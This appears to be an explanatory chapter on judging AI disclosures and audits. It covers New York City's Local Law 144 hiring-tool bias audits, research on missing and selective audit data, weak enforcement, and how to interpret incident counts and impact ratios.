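The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust. They mainly changed how well people felt they understood the adviser. News of success or failure changed the ratings substantially. According to the abstract, the median investment was higher with the mathematically verified adviser (€65,000 against €50,000), but participants also had only €10,000 to invest, so these amounts are unreliable. The money was imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own.

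The participants' reaction seems partly mistaken. The result of one investment is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, because a good adviser can lose money in a bad month. But the proof did not guarantee a profit. It could show, for example, that the adviser would never recommend a risky portfolio to a cautious customer. Someone who mainly wanted to know whether they would make money had good reason to give it little weight.

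### Admitting a failure or waiting for exposure

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before somebody else does. In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), readers found a company more credible when it disclosed a crisis than when another party did, and they tended to see the crisis as less severe. The experiment did not involve AI, but it shows how disclosure can mislead people about the severity of a failure, since the damage is the same whoever announces it.

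Investors seem to react to AI incidents partly according to what the company has already said, as with the cyberattacks that cost companies more when outsiders uncovered them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Investors may have trusted those companies more, or they may have already allowed for the risk, but neither explanation means that the companies' systems were safer.

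Customers should judge an admission mainly by the repairs and evidence that come with it. If an AI assistant leaks data, a frank apology is welcome, but the assistant is no safer until someone limits what it can read or send.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 makes audits compulsory for certain automated tools that employers use to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, employers using these tools have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

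The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the *impact ratio* for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but does not set a minimum.

#### What employers' discretion did to the evidence

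For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have commissioned an audit and not published it.

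Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly complied but not those that broke the law, so they cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor.

Employers' discretion over whether to publish may also have made the published results look better than those of the typical tool. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result had a reason to withhold it, because publishing it could invite a discrimination claim costing far more than the city's fines.

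#### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure can be much higher than the earlier one because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

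The data behind the ratios was often poor. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Missing data can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which gives a comfortable ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

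Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation for the audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. Even so, many of the reassuring results depended on applicants the auditor had left out.

Some audits had little connection with the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit might include few or none of the publishing employer's own applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applications. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which checked the arithmetic but not the tool. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect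 and how to interpret it.

Companies still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not include the number of applicants in each group.

#### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work when the law passed, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had not received a significant number of complaints.

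The state comptroller's review, published that December, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

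The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and was taking a closer interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

More inspectors would help, but they would still need to know which employers to inspect. The city could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses an automated hiring tool and to explain any exemption it claims. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the claimed exemptions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, partly because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

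### How to read an incident count

New York's missing complaints are an example of a wider problem. A count of reports depends on how many incidents happen and on what share of them people report. Suppose a company improves both its safety and its reporting:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share reported | 20% | 80% |
| Reports | 20 | 48 |

Reports more than double while incidents fall by 40%. A journalist who saw only the last row might write that the company's systems were getting worse. A company can make the opposite mistake if it discourages staff from reporting incidents and then celebrates the fall in reports.

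An auditor can estimate the share of incidents a company reports by searching the logs independently and checking how many of the incidents found there the company had reported. Suppose the company reported 20 incidents in the first year and 48 in the second. If it had reported 6 of the 30 incidents the auditor found in the first year, the share is 20%, and dividing 20 by 0.2 gives an estimate of 100 incidents. If it had reported 24 of 30 in the second year, the share is 80%, and dividing 48 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 60.

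An audit can be used to estimate the share of incidents a company reports only if the incidents the auditor finds are as likely as any others to have been reported. Large incidents are easier for both the auditor and the company to notice, so the estimated share will probably be too high and the estimated total number of incidents too low.

Readers without access to the logs can look separately at incidents that are hard to hide, such as deaths. If reports of minor faults rise sharply while deaths stay level or fall, better reporting is a likely explanation. Readers should also account for changes in how much a system is used. For example, if the company in the table tripled its number of users in the second year, incidents per user fell by 80%.

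Incident counts also depend on the choice of database. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 2,872 came from the two databases whose editors select the entries. The rest came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports. Someone who used the two edited databases one year and all three the next could report a threefold increase even if no new incidents had occurred.

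### How to read a clean audit

An audit can be accurate without measuring what the reader wants to know. New York's audits of hiring tools that score applicants compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, a perfect result. The employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women. The selection rates are 15% and 5%, so the impact ratio for interviews, the decision that matters to applicants, is only 0.33.

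The required audit also covers only sex and race. A tool could pass while rejecting most applicants who are over 50 or have a disability. A tool that treats every group equally could also pass even if it is useless at identifying good employees.

### Questions to ask before relying on either

Before relying on a company's disclosures, a reader should ask:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who decided which events counted as incidents? | A company that sets its own definition can leave out awkward cases, as employers could with hiring tools |
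| How many incidents did the company find, and how many did it disclose? | The number of reports alone does not show whether safety is improving |
| Who discovered the incident? | If it was a customer or a journalist, the company's monitoring may have missed others |
| What did the company change, and who tested the change? | An apology can raise trust without making the system safer |
| Do the people affected agree with the account? | They may know of harm that the company cannot see |

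An audit report calls for different questions:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What did the auditor test, and what did they leave out? | A clean result covers only the question asked |
| Whose data did the auditor use? | Pooled or invented data may not resemble the reader's own case |
| How much data was missing? | If the missing cases could reverse the result, the conclusion is weak |
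| Does the measure match the decision people will make with the system? | A tool can pass at the median and fail among the highest scorers |
| What result would have counted as a failure? | One auditor of hiring tools awarded passes, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit that it had failed |
| Where are the earlier audits? | Without them, nobody can see whether results improved or the method changed |

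Buyers, regulators and journalists can reach different conclusions about whether disclosure and audits justify trust. A buyer can make the purchase conditional on the tool passing a test that uses the buyer's own data and cut-off score. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should treat the published audit as evidence about how the tool performs for other users.

A regulator with the necessary powers can demand companies' unpublished audits and their stated reasons for claiming an exemption. It should also test its complaint line before treating a lack of complaints as good news.

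A journalist usually cannot demand documents, but can interview the people affected and save copies of audits before companies replace them. The New York evidence supports reporting that no published audit was found at 373 of 391 employers, but not that 373 employers broke the law.
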